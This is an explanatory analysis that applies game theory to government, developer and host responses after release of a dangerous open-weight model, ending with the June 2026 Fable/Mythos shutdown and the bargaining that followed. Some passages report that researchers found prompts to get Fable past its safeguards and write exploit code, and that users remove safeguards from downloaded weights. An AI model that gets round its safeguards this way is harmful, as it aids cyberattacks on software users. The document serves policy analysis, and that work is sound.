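# How governments, developers and model hosts would respond to one another after a dangerous AI model is released

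## What can still be controlled after release, and the game theory needed

When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Some of these models may be dangerous, meaning that they give many users a serious ability to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Governments can still ban the model, order websites to take it down or punish companies that run it. The developer can hold back its next model. The sites that store weights and the cloud companies that run models for others (distributors, for short) can comply or delay. Each party chooses based partly on what it expects the others to do next, and game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. To use it here, an analyst first has to know what each party can still do after release.

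### Weights, and who controls them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a user's input. The file for a large model can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article from June 2026. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. They usually don't have the training data or the code that produced it, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid calling such models "open-source". The missing data and code matter little for control, since the weights are enough to retrain the model too.

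A hosted model's weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, repair a safeguard when someone gets around it, ban a user, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends these powers, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses. That paper comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body. AI Central reported that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working, while companies running open-weight models on their own machines faced no such deadline. Businesses like open weights partly because no supplier can take the model away, but this also means the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model.

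In practice the distinction is less clear, because many people use open-weight models through somebody else's servers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it and describes it as open but not runnable by most people who have it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also found that eight of the ten models most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, had open weights. Those users depend on a host just as Claude's users do. A government with power over the host can therefore restrict their access, but it can't restrict someone who runs the model on a private cluster.

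This hardware barrier weakens over time. One smaller open model, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, already fits on a single high-end chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year (*Open-weight models*). So the size of a new model delays private use of its abilities by perhaps a year.

### From publication to private copies

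Developers often announce a model and offer it only through their own servers before they publish the weights. Until they upload the weights, they keep every power they have over a hosted model. In July 2026 AISI was waiting to test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had promised the weights for the end of the month. This waiting period has been getting longer, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in the Japanese trade site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. RedMonk thinks the reasons for waiting have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement.

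The developer then publishes the model by uploading its files to a site such as Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. If that site is the only source and the host agrees to take the page down in the first hours, the removal stops all further downloads. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Licences restrain people who worry about lawsuits but do little to restrain others. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Chinese military users, who allegedly adopted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

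Other people then mirror the model by putting copies on other sites, some of them in other countries. The developer can delete its own page, but the model stays available. A government can still pressure the sites and cloud companies within its jurisdiction, but files and users can move to those outside it (displacement). Restriction at this stage makes the model less convenient to get and may cut off the commercial hosts, which would be a real loss to most users of a model the size of Kimi K3, but it won't stop determined people who have the hardware.

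After release, people other than the developer make modified versions of the model, called derivatives. Users can remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the resulting problem. Modifying a released model takes far less money and skill than training a new one, and outsiders can hardly monitor such changes unless the person making them uploads the result. Derivatives can spread without the developer knowing. A takedown order that names one file will not cover derivatives of that file. An order that covers all derivatives requires distributors to recognise them, and nobody has a full list.

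Finally, there are private copies, on machines that no host or developer can see. Restrictions on distribution come too late for these. A government can still prosecute people for what they do with the model, and it can turn to adaptation, which means reducing the harm the model can do without reducing access to it. The standard example is patching vulnerable software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave trusted defenders early access to its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview, and that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could turn public Firefox fixes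 that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

The developer still controls its next release. Copies already in circulation don't gain the next version's abilities unless somebody publishes that version too.

### How near the substitutes are

A restriction on one model achieves less when users can switch to another that is nearly as good. So what a government gains by acting almost always depends partly on the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones.

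Overall, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew to 93 simply because 29 days passed. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

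In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail by more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on its own tasks and estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short, specific tasks. The seven-month figure came from long simulated attacks on a network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Fasano and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. They work for a competitor of Zhipu, but their estimate is in line with the others.

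None of these numbers is stable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that the gap for Chinese models could widen to as much as nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American laboratories get better at stopping competitors from training on their models' outputs. The comparisons also slightly overstate the performance of open-weight models, since they usually measure the largest ones running on a well-equipped host. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, so someone running a private copy on modest hardware is more than three months behind the frontier.

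How much time a restriction gains depends on which model a government restricts. Limiting access to a hosted model delays wider access to the ability in question until an open-weight model catches up, which on current figures takes about half a year for cyberattacks. If the government instead manages to cut its own companies off from Kimi K3.1 Pro, many of them can switch to Ergo and, by Raschka's measure, lose about three months of progress. A three-month setback does little to prevent misuse unless the restricted model has a particular dangerous ability that the substitute lacks. Analysts can't tell this from overall scores, so they should use the gap for the specific harm where it has been measured.

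Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws the stronger conclusion that there is little point in arguing over who may use Anthropic's model because open-weight models are so close behind. That seems too quick, since defenders can find and fix flaws in a lot of software in six months, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time. How much harm follows when that time runs out is a separate dispute. In October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the result would have looked more like an acceleration of existing risk than a step change. Weeks later, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous, and doubted that "fine" had been the right word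 for what was coming.

### Game theory, with a teenager and some car keys

A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. For example, a teenager who borrows the family car on Saturday night can come home on time or late. If the teenager is late, the parent can either do nothing or take away the car keys for a week. Taking the keys also hurts the parent, who then has to drive the teenager everywhere.

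| Outcome | Teenager's payoff | Parent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Home on time | 1 | 3 |
| Late, parent lets it go | 3 | 1 |
| Late, parent takes the keys | 0 | 0 |

A game tree is a diagram of the moves in order, with a fork for every choice and the payoffs at the ends of the branches. In this one, the teenager chooses at the first of two forks, and the parent chooses at the second, which exists only on the "late" branch.

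Backward induction solves the game tree by starting from the last decision. There, the parent gets 1 from letting it go and 0 from taking the keys, so the parent lets it go. The teenager can predict this and expects 3 from staying out and 1 from coming home, so the teenager stays out.

A threat is credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. This parent wouldn't want to take the keys, even if they had announced on Friday that they would. The parent could fix this by arranging beforehand for a neighbour to do the driving, so that taking the keys is worth 2 instead of 0. The parent would then carry out the threat, so the teenager comes home. Governments have the same difficulty. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's appearance, the White House hinted at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had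 signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. The threat's credibility depended on whether Washington would still want the ban in the face of that opposition.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. In the original game, "come home on time" paired with "take the keys if late" is a Nash equilibrium, because the parent never has to carry out the threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium also requires each plan to be the best one from every fork onwards, including forks that the players never reach. This rules out the empty threat and leaves only "late" paired with "let it go".

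If the same thing happens every Saturday, the players are in a repeated game, and the answer can change. A parent who takes the keys once gives up 1 point that week. If the teenager is punctual from then on, the parent gains 2 points in each later week, so the threat may be worth carrying out. On the last Saturday before the teenager leaves home, the threat is empty again. If both know that date, backward induction makes the threat empty in every earlier week too. Developers and governments meet again with every new model and have no known last round, so threats between them are more likely to work.

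Under incomplete information, a player doesn't know something important about another player, usually their payoffs. Suppose the teenager can't tell whether this parent minds driving, and thinks the chance of losing the keys for staying out is *p*. Staying out is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, compared with 1 for coming home, so the threat works if *p* is above two thirds. A parent who hates driving has a reason to hide it, and might take the keys once to look strict. The unknowns are larger after a model's release. A developer may not know how much economic damage a government would accept to enforce a ban, and the government may not know how much harm the model can do.

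Few published game-theoretic models cover all the ways governments, developers and hosts respond to one another after a dangerous AI model is released. Economists and political scientists have modeled parts of the problem, such as bargaining under a threat, sanctions, and the liability of companies that carry other people's content, but an analyst has to combine them. Connecting these models needs the most care. In a bargaining model, for instance, the harm from publication may be a fixed number, when that harm actually depends on what distributors and foreign governments do afterwards. A small numerical example with one government, one developer and one distributor is enough to show such dependencies.

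## Set out the players, their moves and their payoffs

Before choosing any numbers, an analyst should write down who can act after a release, what each player can do, what each knows when acting, and what each wants. The table lists the usual players. "Home government" here means the government whose decision the analyst wants to predict, which may not be the developer's own.

| Player | Moves | What it wants | What it often doesn't know |
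|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing developer | Release or withhold; take down its own page; hold back the next model | Users, revenue, influence | Whether the government will act |
| Rival developers | Lobby; offer a substitute | A bigger share of the market | Whether new rules will hit them too |
| Distributors | Comply, delay, refuse | Fees and traffic without lawsuits | How strictly the government will enforce an order |
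| Home government | Adapt, restrict, do nothing | Less harm, at a low economic and political cost | How much harm the model can do, and how much of it a restriction would reach |
| Foreign governments | Join the restriction, shelter hosts, retaliate | Access to the model; success for their own companies | How far the home government will go |
| Attackers | Download, remove safeguards, switch models | Money or damage | Which flaws defenders have fixed |
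| Defenders | Find flaws, write and install fixes | Systems that keep working | Which flaws attackers have found |

Each player's moves should be limited to things that player controls. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, is a good guide. A host like Hugging Face controls which security checks it runs on files and which access limits it enforces. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions.

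Governments can restrict AI models in several ways besides banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a news article from July 2026, lists measures that US officials had considered, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The OpenAI strategist Dean Ball predicted a softer approach, in which officials would create enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses from using the models, but not so much that the big cloud companies stopped serving them and startups went to "sketchier providers". A first version of the game can treat all of these as one move, restriction, but it will then leave out measures that are easy to impose and avert a little harm.

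Rival developers are also players, because their lobbying changes the government's payoff from a restriction. Their public positions are weak evidence of what they want. OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices.

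### Who moves first

A threat can influence only a decision that hasn't been made yet, so the order of moves matters. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In those eleven days, a threat of sanctions could still have affected whether Moonshot published the weights. After publication, it could affect only later models and the companies hosting this one.

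In some published models, the government moves first. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator announces a minimum safety standard with strict penalties, then a developer builds a general AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a regulator publishes a threshold for what counts as open before the developer decides how open to be. This order suits a law passed well in advance. But the regulator in these models never decides whether to enforce the rule, so they can't show whether a threat of enforcement is credible. A model that tests credibility needs to give the government a move after the release.

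### What a first model can leave out

A first model can assume that the distributor obeys every order, which leaves only the developer and the home government making choices. The distributor then matters only through the controllable share, *s*, which is the fraction of the AI model's harm that a restriction can prevent because it comes from use through channels the government can reach. If distributors ignored half the orders, *s* would be lower, and the government might not bother to issue them.

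Attackers and defenders can also be reduced to two numbers, the harm the AI model does and the part of that harm that patching prevents. But these numbers leave out the race between the two sides. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit. Attackers can also work back to the flaw from a published fix, as in the Firefox case. So if attackers got faster, patching would prevent less harm, even if the government spent just as much on it.

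Landolt and colleagues leave out the government instead. In their game, the laboratory chooses who gets the model and when, and nobody can punish it for choosing badly. They also assume that attackers and defenders see each other's progress perfectly, which makes the game easier to solve but, as they acknowledge, overstates the defenders' strength. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes well-resourced attackers, opportunists and defenders, a distinction an analyst needs to estimate *s* for a real model. But Commey assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced release policy, and leaves a full strategic version for future work.

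An analysis that leaves out rivals may credit a restriction with stopping attackers who only switched to a substitute. It should also include foreign governments, because otherwise it misses displacement and retaliation. That would be a large omission when, as Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Washington and Beijing were both signalling plans to rein in open-weight models.

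Specialists, who make derivatives of a developer's model, are easier to forget, but Laufer and colleagues show why they can matter. In their model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the original developer spends less on safety and relies on the specialist to reach the minimum. A rule for one player can therefore change what another does, and a two-player game that leaves out the other player can't show that effect.

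### The example, with invented numbers

The game starts with the developer's choice to release the model or withhold it, because that choice depends partly on what the developer expects to happen afterwards. If the developer releases the model, the government sees this and then either adapts or restricts. Both players know all the payoffs, including *s*. The payoffs are invented numbers, not estimates for any real model.

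If the developer withholds the model, the government's payoff is 0. If the developer releases it and the government does nothing, the existing copies would do harm of 100, so the government's payoff is −100. Adaptation averts 40 of that harm and costs 15, so the payoff is −100 + 40 − 15 = −75. Restriction averts 100*s* and costs 30, so the payoff is −130 + 100*s*. The table can omit doing nothing because it is always worse than adaptation.

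| Outcome | Developer's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 20 | 0 |
| Developer releases, government adapts | 50 | −75 |
| Developer releases, government restricts | 10 | −130 + 100*s* |

Backward induction starts with the government. It prefers restriction if −130 + 100*s* is greater than −75, so *s* has to exceed 0.55.

Suppose the weights are public and most harmful use happens on private machines or foreign servers, so that *s* is 0.2. Restriction then gives the government −110, which is worse than adapting or even doing nothing, so its threat to restrict isn't credible. The developer foresees this and releases the model, for a payoff of 50 rather than 20.

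Now suppose the model is hosted, and the developer releases it by opening it to customers on its own servers. A government with power over the developer can cut off all use, so *s* is 1. The government gets −30 if it restricts the model and −75 if it doesn't, so its threat to restrict is credible. The developer withholds the model, because it would get 20 from withholding and only 10 from releasing. The two cases differ only in the government's reach, since the model's danger and the developer's payoffs are the same.

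The last mover's payoffs deserve most of the analyst's effort because so much of the outcome depends on them. An analyst who looks only for Nash equilibria can miss a difference in these payoffs. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) compares a challenger who would back down if resisted with one who would attack, and finds that the two cases have the same Nash equilibria but different subgame perfect equilibria.

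The release game has the same problem. At *s* = 0.2, "withhold" paired with "restrict if released" is a Nash equilibrium, but only because the developer never releases the model and so never tests a threat that would not be carried out.

The hosted case has a real counterpart. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government was clearly able to restrict access to hosted models, and did so. The case differs from the example because Anthropic had released the models, while the developer in the example would have withheld them.

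Uncertainty could explain the difference. If a developer thinks the chance of restriction is *p*, releasing is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 50 − 40*p*. This exceeds 20 when *p* is below 0.75, so even a developer who thinks restriction is more likely than not may release. The restriction was also shorter than the example implies, at least for Fable, which came back on 1 July with extra safeguards.

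### Doing both, and avoiding blame

In the example, the government must choose between adaptation and restriction, but a real government can pay for patches and order takedowns in the same week. If the two avert different harm, doing both gives a payoff of −100 + 40 + 100*s* − 15 − 30, or −105 + 100*s*. Doing both beats adaptation alone when *s* exceeds 0.30, because restriction then averts more than the 30 it costs. The developer would then withhold the model at any *s* above 0.30 instead of 0.55.

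That result depends heavily on the assumption that the two measures avert different harm. If they did, then above *s* = 0.6 they would together avert more than the whole 100, which is impossible. They may overlap even at much lower values of *s*, since a patch and a takedown can stop the same attack. Suppose patching averts 40% of whatever harm the restriction leaves. Doing both is then worth −105 + 60*s*, and restriction is worth adding only when *s* is above 0.50. With complete overlap there's no point in doing both, and the threshold goes back to 0.55. So an analyst who doesn't know the overlap should give the threshold as a range, from 0.30 to 0.55.

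Officials may also restrict a model mainly to avoid blame. Suppose that after a bad attack the public would blame a government that had only patched software, and that this blame lowers the government's payoff by *b*. If it can take only one of the two measures, the government restricts once *s* exceeds 0.55 − *b*/100. At *s* = 0.2, blame of more than 35 is enough, even though restriction averts a loss of only 20 and imposes a loss of 30. A ban is therefore poor evidence that officials expect it to work. The blame can also help the government, because a developer who knows about it will expect a restriction and withhold the model.

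Political pressure can also stop a restriction. In the summer of 2026 senior US officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In the example, restriction at *s* = 0.7 gives the government a payoff of −60, only 15 better than adaptation, so an outcry that lowered that payoff by more than 15 would prevent the restriction.

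### Rules that nobody wants to enforce

At *s* = 0.2 the government's payoff is −75. If it could bind itself in advance to restrict, the developer would withhold, and the government would get 0 without having to restrict anything. But if the developer released anyway, restricting would leave the government 35 worse off than adapting, so the commitment would no longer be worth enforcing.

Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains it with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it might announce that it won't build dams for anyone who does. But once the houses are up, the dams are worth building. People know this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers later build the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though the officials aren't short-sighted. Each decision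 is the best available at the time, but nothing makes later officials consider how expectations of their decisions affected people's earlier choices.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says the problem arises only if people's present choices depend on what they expect the government to do later, and those choices affect others. Both conditions hold for a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. The example also requires that the government prefer no release to a release followed by patching. If the model also brought the country benefits worth more than 75, the government would be better off if its threat failed.

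A government that has this problem can try to commit itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to an action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. In the example, the penalty for going back would have to exceed 35 at *s* = 0.2, but only 5 at *s* = 0.5. A weak commitment can therefore work when restriction is already nearly worthwhile.

One way is to make the penalty automatic. American bank supervisors used to have almost complete discretion over when to close a failing bank. A 1991 law requires them to act once a bank's capital falls below set thresholds (Buol and Vaughan 2003, *Rules vs. Discretion*). An equivalent AI statute would bar domestic cloud companies from running any model that fails a specified test, and would give officials no power to waive the ban.

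The government can also hand enforcement to someone with different incentives. *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years* summarises research which found that a country can limit inflation by appointing central bankers whose preferences differ from society's. For AI enforcement at *s* = 0.2, appointing an official who cares more about harm than the average politician doesn't work if the official has to choose one measure. Adaptation leaves harm of 60 at a cost of 15, while restriction leaves 80 at a cost of 30, so even an official who cares only about harm would adapt. The official would have to value enforcement itself, for instance because a legislature judges the agency by how often it acts. Caring more about harm does work if the official can add restriction to adaptation and the two avert different harm. Restriction then averts an extra 20 at a cost of 30, which is worthwhile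 to anyone who gives harm more than one and a half times the weight of cost.

A binding rule can leave the government worse off when the facts are uncertain. Suppose there's a chance *q* that the developer will release even though it expects a restriction, perhaps because it cares more about prestige than the example assumes. The government's expected loss is then 110*q* under a binding rule and 75 if it keeps its discretion, so the rule is better only if *q* is below about 0.68. The government may also have misjudged the model. If the harm turns out to be 10 instead of 100, the rule forces it to accept a loss of 30 to avert a harm of 2. Such surprises may be common. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) found in simulations that the rule a regulator had chosen beforehand was no longer the best one after 43% to 53% of releases.

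If the rule made an exception for cases where restriction would do little good, the developer would count on the exception and release, because at *s* = 0.2 restriction always does little good. A rule deters more than discretion only if it sometimes makes officials do something they would rather not do. Buol and Vaughan therefore think discretion can be better when conditions are uncertain and people already believe what officials say. Officials usually earn that belief by building a reputation over repeated rounds. Stokey gives one reason to want rules anyway. Short-sighted governments sometimes hold office, and a rule that is hard to change limits the damage they can do.

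In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that a regulator would still want to keep later. They study a company that can expand a risky technology but never shrink it, while the company and the regulator both learn about its dangers. The regulator may stop wanting its own rule because, for example, the company changes its behaviour to influence later policy, or the technology has already spread so far that the rule no longer seems worth it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as information comes in, gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only such rule that needs no commitment.

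This is a good argument for letting developers expand hosted access in steps. It applies much less to open weights, because publishing them takes the technology from limited use to unlimited copying all at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume an infinite penalty for the company if it exceeds the cap, which leaves out the hard part of the release game, whether the government would really punish a breach.

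### Common errors

Several people decide what a government does. A prediction based on what "Washington wants" has probably overlooked this if officials contradict one another in public or policy changes without any new fact about the model. The US Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters of the rules regained influence in 2026, partly because of Kimi K3 and partly because the White House staff had changed.

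In the example, suppose a restriction needs two officials to agree. One fears blame worth 40, so this official's threshold is 0.15. The other would face extra industry anger worth 10, so this official's threshold is 0.65. When each official has a veto, the highest threshold determines whether the government restricts. At *s* = 0.5, the second official therefore blocks the restriction, even though the average threshold is 0.40.

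Another error is to assume that somebody can recall a model after its weights are published. An analysis may be making this error if it talks about "withdrawing" published weights or gives restriction the same payoff before and after publication. An analyst who uses *s* = 1 when the true value is 0.2 overstates the value of restriction by 80 and wrongly predicts that the developer will withhold the model.

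The opposite mistake is to treat *s* as zero. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) replies that a ban can reach the download sites and cloud companies. That's a good point about ordinary users, but *s* is a share of harm, not of users. If 80% of users depend on American cloud companies while most attackers run private copies, *s* could still be 0.2. The case for a ban requires evidence about where harmful use takes place, which neither Peng nor MacCarthy gives.

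Analysts also leave out defenders. They have probably done so if every user of the model in their analysis is an attacker, or if they count every loss of access as a gain. Hugging Face says open models can do better than commercial ones at cyber defence. It has an interest in saying so, but even a modest benefit to defenders changes the result. Suppose defenders who lose the model would have used it to avert harm of 10. The payoff from restriction is then −140 + 100*s*, and restriction is better than adaptation only if *s* exceeds 0.65, up from 0.55. The effect could be larger, since Commey shows that restriction may delay defenders more than it delays the best-equipped attackers.

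## Predict the bargaining when the developer can still withdraw the model

In the numerical example, the game ends when the government cuts off a hosted model. In a real dispute, bargaining would probably start there, because the developer can offer to change the model and the government can offer to restore access. An analyst therefore has to predict the deal as well as the restriction. Hosted models are the natural benchmark because their developers can still do almost everything a government might ask. The clearest case is the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

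### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive described this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

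Around 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it the order requiring a licence for foreign users, with a warning of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't identify those users, so it had switched both models off worldwide by about 10 p.m.

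The company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June but later resumed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the ban on Fable and reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

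In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on how it releases these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the commitments include early access for government testers and computing power for their research. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

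### Two accounts of the trigger

According to White House adviser David Sacks, who gave the government's account, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials then reluctantly imposed the controls, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

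Anthropic disputes most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass had revealed minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents.

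The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question, although most of it comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models can produce. An official told Axios that the government worried about Mythos because it was more capable than any other model on the market. If it was, a way around its safeguards could matter even if the first output obtained that way was harmless.

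The bypass may not have been the only reason either. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 the government had approved for Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China.

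The officials' motive matters for predicting this kind of bargaining. A patch should have ended the dispute if they were worried about the bypass, but they would also have wanted a say in who got access if they had stopped trusting Anthropic to choose its customers. The settlement included both a patch for Fable and an approved list for Mythos, so we can't tell from it which worry came first.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

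Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used two parts of American export law. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.

Export rules may not cover access to a hosted model, because the user never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably isn't a "release". The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests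 that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a hosted model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training on them (distillation), so access is equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule excludes the version that runs on a computer, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That argument seems better, but it supports controls only on those answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the whole of both models.

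Rozenshtein still considers the authority plausible, so a court could have ruled for either side. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, only a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. The legal doubt matters to an analyst mainly because it affected what each side could expect from waiting for a judge.

### Bargaining when delay is costly

Economists often analyse such talks with a bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Each round without agreement makes the gain worth less to both.

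Suppose, again with invented numbers, that bringing the AI model back on agreed terms is worth 60 more to the government and the developer together than leaving it off. They divide the 60 through the terms of the deal, since strict testing commitments favour the government and light ones favour the developer. Each day of delay takes 10% off what a deal is worth to the developer and 5% off what it's worth to the government.

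Let *g* be the government's share when it makes the offer, and *d* the developer's share when the developer makes it. The government only has to match what the developer could get by refusing and making its own offer tomorrow, which is worth 0.90*d* today, so *g* = 1 − 0.90*d*. By the same reasoning, *d* = 1 − 0.95*g*. Solving the two equations gives *g* ≈ 0.69, so the government gets about 41 of the 60 and the developer about 19. The side that loses less from waiting gets the better terms, so if the daily losses were swapped, the government's share would fall to about 0.34.

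This changes the prediction for the hosted case. The developer gets 20 from withholding the model and 10 if the government restricts it, so it withholds. But if a restriction leads to a deal worth 19 more, then releasing is worth 29 even to a developer who is certain that the government will restrict. The threat deters only a developer who expects to keep less than 10 of the 60. An analyst who treats every ban as permanent will therefore overestimate how well bans deter. (It's doubtful that Anthropic reasoned this way. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.)

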